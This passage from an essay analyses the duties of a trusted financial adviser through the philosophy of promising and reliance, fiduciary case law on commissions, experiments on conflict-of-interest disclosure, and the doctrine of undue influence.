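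The principle of fidelity is stricter. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn, 2021) sets out its conditions in full. A man voluntarily and intentionally leads a woman to expect that he will do something unless she agrees otherwise. He knows she wants to be sure of it, he acts in order to assure her, and they both openly understand all of this. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has some special justification. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, points out that, unlike the other principles, this one is not satisfied by a warning or compensation, and it applies even if the other person has done nothing in reliance. Scanlon's example is a man who asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The promise binds even though he would have done nothing differently without it.

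By this principle, an adviser who took the commission and later refunded the $89,000 would still have wronged his client, because her agreement to move the money did not permit him to stop acting for her. The principle concerns doing a definite thing, but it applies to him even though he left the details open. Hinchman's *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* quotes and partly disputes a passage in which Baier says that people who invite trust typically give assurance only that the truster's welfare is "in good hands". On Baier's view, the definite thing the adviser has to do is use his judgement for his client's benefit. Hinchman argues that a person can be true to a promise without doing exactly what she promised. For example, an adviser who had promised to keep a client in a certain fund would hardly betray her by getting her out on the day the police arrested its manager.

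### Can assurance alone create the duty?

Lewinsohn thinks the conditions in Scanlon's principle of fidelity are too easy to meet. In one example, the father of Jacob, a high school student, is losing sleep because he fears his son will enlist in a war. Jacob doesn't promise not to enlist, but he explains why he wouldn't want to: he objects to the war, he has recurring shin splints, and he plans to go to university with the love of his life. His father is reassured. Then the couple breaks up, a friend dies in the fighting, and Jacob decides to enlist. He seems to have met all of Scanlon's conditions, but Lewinsohn denies that he owes it to his father to stay home, as he would if he had promised.

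If Lewinsohn is right, it matters how the adviser reassured his client. If he said "I live off referrals, so I'd be mad to cheat you", he gave her grounds for a prediction, much as Jacob's reasons did, whereas if he said "Leave it to me", he asked her to count on him. But even if he made only the first remark, he would still have to tell her about the commission. By the principle of loss prevention, Jacob would likewise owe his father at least an early warning if his father had turned down a job abroad to be near him at university.

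Scanlon's account may also be circular. Suppose a man promises a woman something he has no other reason to do. His promise gives her reason to expect him to do it only if the promise binds him, but on Scanlon's account the promise binds him only if she expects him to do it. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace answer that the social practice of promising creates a first obligation, which supports her expectation. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against their charge of circularity, but objects that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. The problem is less serious for advisers, because clients usually have other reasons to expect decent service, such as an adviser's licence or past conduct.

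A person can accept an assurance that she does not believe. In *Promising by Normative Assurance*, Passi (2023) discusses a father who promises to come to his daughter's soccer match. She doubts that he will, but she accepts the promise because he insists. Passi concludes that a promisor need only lead the promisee to believe that he would wrong her by not doing what he says he will do, and she must freely accept this. He does not have to convince her that he will do it. This would explain why an adviser still has a duty to a client who has a low opinion of him.

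### Telling, hinting and lying

Hinchman's account of telling explains how someone can use another person's trust while avoiding responsibility for it. A speaker can influence what a listener believes by supplying evidence, in which case the listener remains responsible for the conclusion she draws. Or he can tell her something, inviting her to take his word for it, and she can then hold him to account if he has no good reason to believe it. In Hinchman's example, Stephen wants to convince Anna that she was cruel to her mother but knows that telling her would start a row. He wonders aloud, as if to himself, whether her mother looked sad and whether some of the remarks were a bit cruel. If this works, Anna concludes that she was cruel without Stephen having told her so.

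An adviser could do the same by remarking, as if to himself, that several of his older clients have been sleeping badly since they read about the last crash. The remark influences the client because she trusts him, but if she later complains, he can say he never told her to worry. Hinchman allows that in a case like this, a speaker exploits a relationship of trust without inviting trust on the particular point. The client's complaint would have to rest on the general invitation the adviser gave her ten years earlier.

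In *What Is Wrong with Lying?* (2007), Paul Faulkner argues that telling someone something invites her trust, that her trust can give her a reason to believe it, and that a liar can manipulate her through that reason. Hinchman notes that David Simpson had earlier treated lying as a form of betrayal on similar grounds. This does not directly settle the case of the adviser in the example, who tells no lies about crashes. But he also recommends a fund. For Hinchman, someone who advises in the full sense speaks from a perspective of care for the other person, so by recommending the fund, the adviser invites her to trust that it would be good for her. He can abuse that invitation even if every factual statement he makes is true.

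This complicates the contrast with the stranger, because he also invites her trust when he recommends the fund. The two cases differ partly in degree. The stranger invites her to take his word once, and she has little reason to accept, whereas the adviser has invited her to stop watching her savings altogether.

### Vulnerability without an invitation

Robert Goodin gives a rival explanation in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He holds that people have special responsibilities to protect those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions and choices, and that this accounts for the duties of promisors, professionals, friends and parents. On this view, inviting reliance matters only because it tends to make someone vulnerable.

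Suppose the client's neighbour, a retired fund manager, hears that she is about to switch funds, and he knows about the charges and the commission. A warning from him would save her $89,000. Goodin's principle plausibly implies that he should give it, and many people would agree. But once he has warned her, he has probably done all he needs to. He doesn't have to review her savings every year, or tell her which funds he is paid to praise if he never discusses funds with her. The adviser does have to do such things, even though he knows no more than the neighbour.

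Goodin could reply that she is more vulnerable to the adviser, because she has entrusted her savings to him. But she would be just as vulnerable to the neighbour if she secretly copied his investments and had no other source of advice. Suppose he finds out, then moves his money into something risky that suits a rich man of eighty. She may lose as much as any adviser could cost her. Perhaps he should tell her that his choices would not suit her, but he has no duty to choose investments with her needs in mind. An adviser who had told her to follow his choices would have that duty, and the invitation is the only obvious difference between the two cases.

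The law draws a similar line where money is at stake, but it is less strict about requiring an invitation where someone might be hurt. Gergen describes a father who stands at a street corner every morning to see his own child across. Other parents come to rely on him and let their children walk to school alone. He never invited this, but if he knows about it, he has to tell them before he leaves the corner unattended. Goodin's principle explains this duty better than any theory of invitations. The duty is only to give notice, though, so the father can still stop going to the corner.

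### Trust that nobody invited

Invited reliance is one of several grounds for these duties. Infants show most clearly that there are others. A baby cannot understand an invitation, yet his parents owe him far more than an adviser owes a client. An unconscious patient cannot accept an invitation either. A hospital that runs an emergency department does invite the public to rely on it, and the patient may have planned his life around having one nearby. But a surgeon would owe as much care to a tourist who had never heard of the hospital. In these cases, it seems to be enough that the person is vulnerable and someone has taken charge of him.

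Unwelcome trust is a bigger concern with adults. Baier requires that the trusted person have some chance to decline the trust and to warn the truster that he is declining it. This condition stops people from imposing demanding duties on anyone they choose to depend on. Suppose a woman tells a colleague that he is the only person she can talk to, and begins to ring him every night. He has not agreed to be her counsellor and may say so. But if he takes the calls for a year and tells her that she can always ring, he can no longer claim that she forced the role on him.

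Silence is harder to interpret. If the neighbour discovers that his admirer copies his investments and says nothing, his silence alone does not mean he has accepted her trust. But he has had the opportunity Baier describes, and the longer he waits to use it, the weaker his complaint that the trust was unwelcome.

The person invited to rely also needs a chance to refuse. Passi imagines a boss who walks into a subordinate's office and promises to have sex with her if she ever changes her mind and wants to. Passi argues that she should be able to reject the promise outright, not merely release him from it later. Manipulators often impose unwanted assurances, for example by doing unrequested favours and then speaking as if the other person had come to depend on them.

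### Advertisements and disclaimers

Firms invite reliance from people they never meet. Perry's test depends only on what a reasonable person could take someone's conduct to mean, so it can apply to a slogan, a uniform or the layout of a website. Most advertising invites very little reliance. Nobody can reasonably plan around a café's claim to serve the best coffee in town, for example. But if a bank calls its sales staff "advisers" and advertises that they will look after customers' savings as carefully as their own, it invites customers to stop checking and has little ground to object when they do.

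Such firms often add a disclaimer, such as that nothing they say is advice. Hinchman's account suggests that a disclaimer works when the listener understands it and can check the claim elsewhere. Suppose a speaker tells a friend that the Liar Paradox is older than the friend thinks, adds "but don't take my word for it", and names a book where the friend can look it up. The speaker still asserts the claim but no longer invites his friend to trust him on it. The friend understands this and can consult the book. Likewise, an adviser could tell his client that he earns a commission on one of two funds and that the client should ask someone independent.

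But a line of small print rarely has this effect if everything else about the firm puts the customer at ease. She can still reasonably think the firm wants her to rely on it, and usually it does. If the firm would lose most of its sales if customers took the disclaimer seriously, it is counting on them to ignore it. It then fails Baier's expressibility test, because it could not openly admit this without putting them on their guard. A disclaimer may protect the firm in court, but morally it does little unless it reaches the customer before she relies on the firm and gives her a real reason to look elsewhere.

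### Inviting reliance and exploiting it

The duty not to invite reliance that one will not honour is different from the duty not to exploit reliance already given. An adviser who takes on a client while planning to ignore her file breaks the first duty, even if he never tries to sell her anything. An adviser who takes on a client in good faith, serves her honestly for ten years and then uses her trust to earn a commission breaks the second. A neighbour whose admirer copies his investments has not invited reliance, so he cannot break the first duty. He would break the second if he bought shares in a worthless company, waited for his admirer to copy him and push up the price, and then sold.

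So a person can escape the first duty by refusing someone's trust, but not the second. The colleague who never wanted the nightly phone calls can stop answering them, but he still must not use what he learned from them to get the woman to take over his weekend shifts.

The two duties also differ in how they apply to gullible people. Someone who makes a modest remark is not to blame if a very credulous listener stakes her savings on it, so it makes sense to limit the first duty to reliance that the speaker could reasonably expect. The second duty should have no such limit, because a manipulator who picks his victim for her gullibility can hardly use it as a defence. *A Wrong Turn* (2018) criticises American courts for letting fraudsters escape liability by arguing that a reasonable person would not have believed them. It objects that even a small child understands that it is wrong to exploit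 someone's gullibility or frailty.

### What makes the duty stricter

In the client's case, a stronger invitation to rely on the adviser gives him more to do, even if her stake and her alternatives stay the same. If he had only said, "Here are two funds I like, but do look at the charges yourself," he would still have had to avoid misleading her about the charges, but he would not have had to monitor them for her. Because he told her to leave it to him, checking the charges became his job. A late or casual warning is also less adequate after a stronger invitation, because he has taught her not to look for one.

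Suppose she had $2,000 to invest instead of $200,000. The more expensive fund would cost her about $890 over the 20 years. Scanlon's principles on manipulation, due care and loss prevention all refer to significant loss, so they may require less of the adviser here, or nothing. The principle of fidelity does not refer to loss. He must still use his judgement for her benefit, and he still wrongs her if he uses it for his own, although less seriously. The amount at stake therefore seems to affect how much trouble he must take, and how bad it is if he fails, more than whether he has the duty.

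Her alternatives affect what he can do to put things right. Before she moves the $200,000, he can meet the requirement of loss prevention by telling her the truth, because she can still leave the money where it is. If he tells her after five years and she switches back at once, she will still be about $24,000 short at the end of the 20 years. If he tells her after ten years, she will be about $47,000 short. In either case, he would have to pay her the difference as well as warn her. If she turned down an honest adviser long ago because this one told her she did not need the other, and she is now too old or ill to start again with someone new, resigning will no longer fulfil his duty, and he may have to stay until he has found her someone better.

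## What advisers owe as fiduciaries

Like Perry, courts look at what an adviser's conduct would lead a reasonable client to expect. But they treat him as a fiduciary only if he has undertaken to act for the client alone, which most people who invite reliance don't do. A fiduciary must keep his own interests out of the matter completely, and the client can have a claim against him even if he caused her no loss.

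### How someone becomes a fiduciary

Some people become fiduciaries by taking up a recognised role. A trustee, company director or business partner owes fiduciary duties from the start, whatever the beneficiary thinks of him. Others become fiduciaries because of how a particular relationship develops. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, calls these routes status-based and fact-based, drawing on the legal scholars Tamar Frankel and Paul Miller. On the fact-based route, he says, someone becomes a fiduciary by giving an express or implied undertaking to act in another person's interest, if that person reasonably relies on it. He credits this view to Miller and to James Edelman, an Australian judge and scholar.

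The UK Supreme Court, in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), examined what such an undertaking must contain. Three customers had bought cars on credit. Each dealer arranged the loan, took a commission from the lender, and told the customer either nothing about it or only that the lender might pay one. The customers argued that a dealer becomes a fiduciary when he picks a loan as suitable for a customer and she relies on his choice. The lenders answered with the example of a wine waiter who recommends a bottle as a perfect match for the food. The waiter influences the diner's choice, but nobody thinks he has given up the restaurant's interest in selling wine.

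The court agreed with the lenders on this point. It held that a person takes on fiduciary duties when he assumes responsibility for managing someone else's property or affairs, and knows or ought to know that the other person will expect him to put his own interests aside. A car dealer who offers to find a customer a good loan does not meet this test, because he is still openly trying to sell a car. The test is objective, so people can become fiduciaries without meaning to. In the Victorian case of *Lyell v Kennedy*, a man took it on himself to manage land for heirs whom nobody had yet identified, and the judges held him to the duties of an agent.

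Neither trust nor vulnerability is enough to create a fiduciary duty. The court pointed out that people may trust a plumber to do a job properly without making him a fiduciary. It called the relationship of trust and confidence "the consequence, and not the cause" of a fiduciary duty, and took the same view of vulnerability. So Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable does not describe fiduciary law, and the neighbour whose investments the client secretly copied would not be her fiduciary. Ethan Leib argues that friends can be fiduciaries, but on the court's view this would require an undertaking within the friendship.

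The stranger in the client's case is much like the car dealers, because he has something to sell and never offers to act for her. The adviser told her to leave it to him, and she did for ten years, which is good evidence of an undertaking. The evidence would be weaker if she had always known that he lived on commissions, since the court was reluctant to infer a promise of loyalty from someone with an obvious financial interest in the sale.

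The adviser might also argue that his contract disclaims fiduciary duties. Lange, citing Frankel and Deborah DeMott, holds that an undertaking can bind someone even if the contract disclaims it. The UK Supreme Court gives contracts more weight. It held that fiduciary duties must fit the contract's terms, and accepted that a very precise term may leave no room for them. But it also considers the wider dealings between the parties, so a disclaimer would not necessarily release an adviser who had spent ten years telling his client to leave decisions to him.

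### Loyalty and its two rules

Lange lists four fiduciary duties: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A loyal adviser does not put his own or anyone else's interests before his client's, and a careful one uses reasonable skill and effort. An adviser who misreads a table of charges is careless but not disloyal. Good faith requires him to be honest and to use his powers for the purpose his client intended. Candour requires him to tell her what she needs to know, even if she has not asked. English judges reserve the word "fiduciary" for duties that only fiduciaries owe, which excludes care, since drivers and builders owe that too.

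Two strict rules protect the duty of loyalty. The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to put himself in a position where his own interest might conflict with the beneficiary's. The no-profit rule forbids him to keep any benefit that he gets from his position. The beneficiary can waive either rule, but only by giving fully informed consent after he has disclosed all the material facts to her. Mentioning that he may receive a commission isn't enough. The no-profit rule covers profits he makes openly as well as the "secret profits" that lawyers often speak of, unless she has agreed to them.

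If the client's adviser is a fiduciary, he breaks both rules. Suppose the more expensive fund pays him a commission of 1% of the money she moves, or $2,000. In English law, the commission belongs to her from the moment he receives it, and she can claim it even if the new fund does better than her old one. If she claims her $89,000 loss instead, she has to prove that his breach caused it.

### Breach without harm or bad intent

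The no-profit rule goes back at least to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The child could not have had the lease anyway, and nobody proved fraud, but the court made the trustee hand over both the lease and the profits. The Lord Chancellor feared that if trustees could take leases for themselves, few would try hard to renew them for their beneficiaries.

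In *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), Boardman, the solicitor to a family trust, and a member of the family bought control of a company in which the trust held shares. They used their own money and information they had acquired while acting for the trust. They acted honestly, and the purchase made money for both them and the trust's beneficiaries. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held by three to two that they must give up their profits, although it allowed them generous payment for their work.

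A fiduciary who profits from a breach of duty cannot keep the money by arguing that he would have made it anyway. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), several people had diverted a business opportunity from the firms they worked for and made net profits of $179 million. They asked the court to let fiduciaries keep any profit that they could have made without breaking their duties. All seven judges dismissed the appeal. Lord Briggs, in the leading judgment, explained that the rule exists to stop fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, not to compensate for loss. It would deter them less if they could hope to keep the money by arguing that they could have earned it without a breach.

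The US Supreme Court reached a similar result for investment advisers in *SEC v Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). The firm bought shares, recommended them in its newsletter as long-term investments, and sold its own holdings when the price rose. It may have believed every recommendation. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, could make the firm disclose this practice without showing that the firm had harmed its clients or meant to.

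These cases do not settle whether betrayal wrongs people who lose nothing from it, because a strict rule can be a good deterrent even if some people who break it have done nothing seriously wrong.

### Manipulation that sellers get away with

A seller dealing at arm's length must not lie, and a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. But he generally has no duty to tell the buyer that a cheaper product exists, or that he earns more from the one he recommends, so ordinary contract law gives little help to a buyer who isn't told these things.

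Consumer law may give her more. One of the car buyers, Mr Johnson, won his case under a British statute that lets courts reopen unfair credit agreements. The commission came to 25% of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025). The dealer's documents also gave the false impression that it was choosing from a panel of lenders, when one lender had a right of first refusal. The court ordered that lender to pay him the commission with interest. Non-disclosure is enough by itself against a fiduciary who keeps a commission, but under this statute the court had to weigh all of these facts together, and it said that non-disclosure alone would not always be enough.

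A fiduciary's duties also affect what he may say. An adviser recommending a new fund can describe the worst crashes on record, but candour requires him to add that the fund would fall just as far, because that is the fact most likely to change his client's mind. He can even frighten her if she is taking foolish risks, but he cannot in good faith stir up a fear that his recommendation does nothing to relieve. Because he stands to earn a commission, he should not steer her towards the fund unless she knows about the commission and agrees to it.

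In court, the client would probably rely on the commission, which is much easier to prove than his reasons for talking about crashes. She would not have to show that he manipulated her. He would have broken the same two rules if he had recommended the fund in a dry two-line email without mentioning the commission. If he instead played on her fear of poverty to stop her giving her savings to a fraudster, and earned nothing by it, he would have manipulated her but broken neither rule, because he had no conflict of interest and made no profit. So the two rules restrain manipulation mainly by removing a common motive for it, and they give only indirect support to the claim that manipulation is a more serious wrong when an adviser does it.

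### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

A client can consent to a commission only if she knows about it, so the rules rely heavily on disclosure, as do regulators. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found that virtually every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that disclosure can make matters worse. Cain describes their experiment in his dissertation of the same title. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, each worth $10 to $30, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned more for accurate guesses. The advisers examined the jars closely, knew the range of values, and gave the estimators written suggestions. One group of advisers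 also earned more when the guesses were accurate. Two other groups earned more when the guesses were too high, and estimators advised by one of these groups saw this disclosed in large bold type under each suggestion.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
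| Amount by which it exceeded the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimators knew about the conflict. The estimators discounted the advice more, by about $2.50, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. Cain suggests that advisers may expect a discount and inflate their advice to make up for it, or that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect he calls moral licensing.

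The experiment has two weaknesses. The differences in earnings between the two conflicted groups just missed statistical significance. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess nearer the truth. The average jar held $18.16, which almost matched the average guess under disclosure, although individual guesses were less accurate. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. They had better information this time and kept the same adviser throughout, and the advisers wrote out the disclosures by hand. Estimators now discounted conflicted advice significantly, but Cain reports that disclosure affected each side's earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

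Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In six experiments reported in *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), people who learned of a conflict could trust the advice less yet feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser get what he wanted. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes another source of pressure, found in four more experiments, three of them about medical advice. People worry that if they reject the advice, they will seem to be accusing the adviser of bias. In a field study described in the Los Angeles Times, a man advised passengers taking a survey to choose a lottery. Without his advice, 8% chose it, and with it, 20% did. When he disclosed that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they said they trusted him less.

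The client would probably find it harder to refuse an adviser she has known for ten years than a man she has just met. If so, disclosure may protect her least with the adviser she has known for years, even though she needs the most protection there.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained auditors to pose as clients of practising advisers in the Boston area (Washington Monthly, *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor*, 2012). Some auditors presented portfolios that chased recent returns, a habit from which advisers profit. Others had a large holding in one company's stock, or low-fee index funds, from which advisers earn little. The advisers often encouraged the return-chasing. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the auditor, much like the client, already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. In *Conflicts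 of interest in the investment industry*, ideas42 estimates that such conflicts reduce individual investors' returns by about 1% on average, the same as the difference in charges between the client's two funds.

The audit did not test disclosure, and it cannot show what the advisers believed. Some may sincerely have preferred the expensive funds. In the coin experiment, advisers who stood to gain from high guesses privately valued the jars at over a dollar more than the other advisers, although the difference could be due to chance. If advisers often persuade themselves in this way, it makes sense for the conflict and profit rules to ignore intent.

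Researchers disagree about how far the laboratory results apply to real advice. Some experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm disclosure does. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They found that mandatory disclosure can still make things worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition would do little for the client in the example, because she stopped looking at other advisers ten years ago.

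The adviser should still tell her about the commission. But if she switches funds anyway to avoid embarrassing him, a warning no longer seems enough to satisfy Scanlon's principle of loss prevention. He should also let her decide at home, or after talking to someone else. Refusing the commission would be safer still, because her protection would then not depend on how she reacts to the warning, and the no-conflict rule already favors refusal.

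### Contract, power or trust

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two American scholars of law and economics, deny that fiduciary duties have any special moral basis. As Lange summarises their view, the duties are default contract terms that the parties would have agreed on if they had bargained. A client cannot list in advance every choice her adviser should make, or watch him make it, so a general term requiring loyalty suits them both. On this account, she can waive the rules because they are defaults, and the no-profit rule is so strict because misconduct that is hard to detect takes a heavier penalty to deter.

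The contractarian theory has more trouble with people who never made a contract. The child in *Keech v Sandford* did not bargain with anyone, although a contractarian can reply that whoever set up the trust did so for him. Nobody bargained for the unknown heirs in *Lyell v Kennedy*. A contractarian could ask what they would have agreed to, but he would no longer be relying on an actual agreement, and his answer would be hard to distinguish from an account of what was fair to them.

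Miller starts from power instead. On his theory, a fiduciary has discretionary power over another person's practical interests. That power is really the other person's, so he may use it only for her. This fits the rule that his profits belong to her as soon as he receives them. It also fits Lord Leggatt's separate opinion in *Rukhadze* that the true rule forbids a fiduciary to use the beneficiary's property, information or opportunities for himself. But power cannot be the whole explanation because, as Lange points out, employers have discretionary power over their employees without being fiduciaries. Lange therefore also requires an undertaking, as does the UK Supreme Court.

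Carolyn McLeod and Emma Ryman give trust a larger place, connecting the fiduciary relationship with both trust and the beneficiary's autonomy. But Matthew Harding has questioned how far fiduciary law rests on trust, and trust is clearly missing in some cases. A trustee can owe duties to unborn grandchildren, who do not trust anyone. A client who thinks her adviser is a crook, but has left her savings with him because moving them is too much trouble, can still make him hand over a secret commission. In this respect fiduciary law is closer to Hawley's account of trust than to Baier's.

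## How courts judge persuasion by a trusted person

Under fiduciary law, the client can claim her adviser's commission without proving how he talked her into the new fund. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts examine the persuasion itself, or what they can infer about it. A claimant who wins can have the transaction set aside. The doctrine can also apply when the other party is not a fiduciary, such as her husband or employer.

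### The American rule

The best-known American definition of undue influence is in section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that judges may choose to follow. It defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone whom the persuader dominates, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that he will not act against her welfare.

The client would rely on the second possibility. Her adviser does not dominate her, since she could dismiss him at any time, but after ten years she is justified in assuming that he will not steer her into a worse fund. Someone who assumed the same of a stranger selling a fund might suffer just as much, but the assumption would be harder to justify.

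The definition does not explain what makes persuasion unfair. LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* summarizes an American case that adopted the definition. A woman with a known history of psychiatric illness sold her land after several people persuaded her to. She did not know that they were the buyers' agents. The court held that she could escape the contract, for reasons that had little to do with what the agents said to her. Her illness made her easy to persuade, the price was grossly inadequate, and she had no independent advice.

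Boyle (2024) argues in *Undoing Undue Influence* that decisions of this kind have become too subjective, and proposes that claimants should no longer have to show that they were vulnerable. This might help the client, who is competent and whose only weakness was trusting the wrong man. But judges would still need a way to distinguish unfair persuasion from ordinary hard selling.

### The English steps

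English judges have set out the procedure in more detail, most fully in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). Lord Nicholls, who gave the main speech, distinguished cases of overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, from cases where one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, perhaps without saying anything a bystander would notice. He said the second kind typically arises when someone trusts another person to look after her affairs and that person "betrays this trust by preferring his own interests".

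In a case of the second kind, the claimant usually begins by showing that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he had gained ascendancy over her. She does not have to prove this in some relationships, because courts conclusively presume that parents have influence over their children, solicitors over their clients and doctors over their patients, among others. Lord Nicholls did not mention financial advisers, so the client would probably have to prove that she trusted hers. Letting him manage her savings for ten years would be good evidence.

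Next, the client has to point to a transaction that calls for explanation. The test comes from Lord Justice Lindley, a Victorian judge, who asked whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, relationship, charity or other ordinary motives. Without this requirement, as Lord Nicholls remarked, courts would have to presume that a child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. The client may struggle to meet it, because many people buy funds that charge 1.2% a year. Her stronger argument is that she already held an equally safe fund at a sixth of the price.

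If she shows both things, the court may infer that the adviser abused his influence unless he produces evidence against it. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, but the judge still has to decide on all the evidence whether there was undue influence. A separate, conclusive presumption about solicitors and doctors establishes only that they had influence, not that they misused it.

The shift in the burden of proof matters because people who trust each other often talk in private. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father short of money got his children to put up their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. Nobody could produce direct evidence that he had pressured them. But the children were still partly under his control and knew little about business, so the judge put the burden on him to explain the arrangement. He did not come to court, and the children won.

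The trusted person can rebut the presumption by showing that the claimant made up her own mind, usually with the help of independent advice. Lord Nicholls warned that advice isn't always enough, since a person can understand exactly what she is giving away and still be acting under someone else's influence. But he also accepted that competent adults may reject good advice for their own reasons. If the client had gone through the charges with an accountant and still switched funds, her adviser would have a fairly strong defence.

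### A gift to a sisterhood

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the claimant satisfied all these steps although nobody had obviously behaved badly towards her. Allen (2022) describes how a priest introduced Miss Allcard, who had inherited money from her father, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked for the poor. She joined it in 1870 and accepted its vow of poverty and rule of obedience. Over the next few years she gave the mother superior large sums of money and some railway stock. She left for the Roman Catholic Church in 1879 and sued to recover her gifts in 1885.

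The trial judge rejected her claim. She had known the sisterhood's rules early on, and her brother, a barrister, had advised her. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent and had taken good advice, though not legal advice.

The Court of Appeal looked at Miss Allcard's situation in 1874, when she gave the stock. It presumed that the mother superior had influence over her because of their religious relationship. Miss Allcard had given away almost everything she owned, which ordinary motives could hardly explain, so the mother superior had to show that the gifts were made freely. She could not, because the rules forbade a sister to seek outside advice without the mother superior's consent. Miss Allcard's intelligence did not settle the matter, because the judges wanted to know whether she had had a real opportunity to think about the gifts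 away from the mother superior's influence.

The judges found that nobody had pressured Miss Allcard and that the mother superior had kept nothing for herself. Even so, Miss Allcard lost only because she had waited six years after leaving before she sued.

### Wives and their husbands' debts

The *Etridge* judgment covered eight cases in which a wife had put up her home as security for debts of her husband or his company. English courts do not automatically presume that a husband has influence over his wife, so she must prove that she trusted him with their finances. That is often easy, but it is harder to show that the transaction calls for explanation. Lord Nicholls held that a guarantee of this kind ordinarily does not, because a couple's fortunes usually rise and fall together. He also allowed husbands some exaggeration about their businesses' prospects. But a husband abuses his influence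 if his wife leaves the major financial decisions to him and he puts his own interests before hers.

Mrs Etridge signed the documents without reading them. Her solicitors falsely told the bank that they had explained the contents to her. But the judges found no sign that her husband had bullied her or abused her trust, and the trial judge believed that she would have signed even after a full explanation. She lost to the bank, and her claim against the solicitors brought her £2.

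Mrs Harris's case is more troubling. By her account, her husband took her to a solicitor's office and asked her to trust him, and she signed documents she did not understand. She died before the appeal was heard, so her husband, as her executor, relied on his own alleged undue influence to keep the house. Lord Scott thought her account raised no presumption of undue influence because it was consistent with a normal, trusting marriage. The case could go to trial only because the bank had conceded the point earlier.

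A wife's trust in her husband therefore helps her to prove that he had influence over her, but it also makes it look natural that she signed whatever he put in front of her. A client who signed away her house because her solicitor asked her to trust him would have a much stronger case.

The trial judge found that Mrs Bennett's husband had used "moral blackmail amounting to coercion and victimisation". This is overt undue influence, so she did not need to rely on the presumption. The House of Lords allowed her appeal.

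The judges also had to decide when a bank should lose its security because of a husband's private conduct. They held that a bank must take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The same applies when a husband guarantees his wife's debts, and to unmarried couples if the bank knows about the relationship. In future, the bank should write to the wife directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, and send the solicitor the financial details. The solicitor should meet her without her husband, explain that she could lose her home, and make clear the decision is hers. But the solicitor may also act for her husband, and normally can't veto a guarantee that seems unwise.

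Lord Bingham thought that these steps should almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. That seems right, since a solicitor can correct a false account of a loan in an hour, but her husband may still pressure her to sign when she gets home.

### The same words from a stranger

If the stranger had used the same words to frighten the client into the more expensive fund, she probably could not get the purchase undone. She had not entrusted her affairs to him, so she would have to prove that he had put improper pressure on her. His warning of a crash was not a threat, because he had no power to cause one, and he said nothing false.

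Courts treat persuasion by a trusted person differently from persuasion by a stranger, partly because of evidence. A trusted adviser who gains from a transaction that is bad for his client may well have abused her trust, while a stranger who gains from a sale may just be a good salesman. But the difference would remain even if the client had recorded both conversations. Lord Nicholls held that a husband whose wife looks to him for the major financial decisions owes her candour and fairness. Much the same seems true of the adviser, but the stranger owes her no such candour. Saprai (2019) explains the doctrine similarly in *Undue Influence and Exploitation*. Most contracts involve only thin trust between what Lon Fuller called "friendly strangers", but in a close relationship one person may exploit the relationship itself.

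The way courts judge persuasion by a trusted person supports the claim about betrayal more directly than the fiduciary rules do, because the relationship affects whether the persuasion was improper at all. The support is still limited, because a court can set a transaction aside without deciding how badly anyone behaved.

Courts can also undo a transaction between strangers under a neighbouring doctrine, unconscionable dealing, if one party took advantage of the other's serious disadvantage. Bigwood (2011), in *Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand*, cites an Australian case in which buyers supplied an alcoholic with rum before he sold to them at far too low a price. He didn't have to trust them to have a remedy. But the client's fear of a crash is ordinary and would hardly count as a serious disadvantage.

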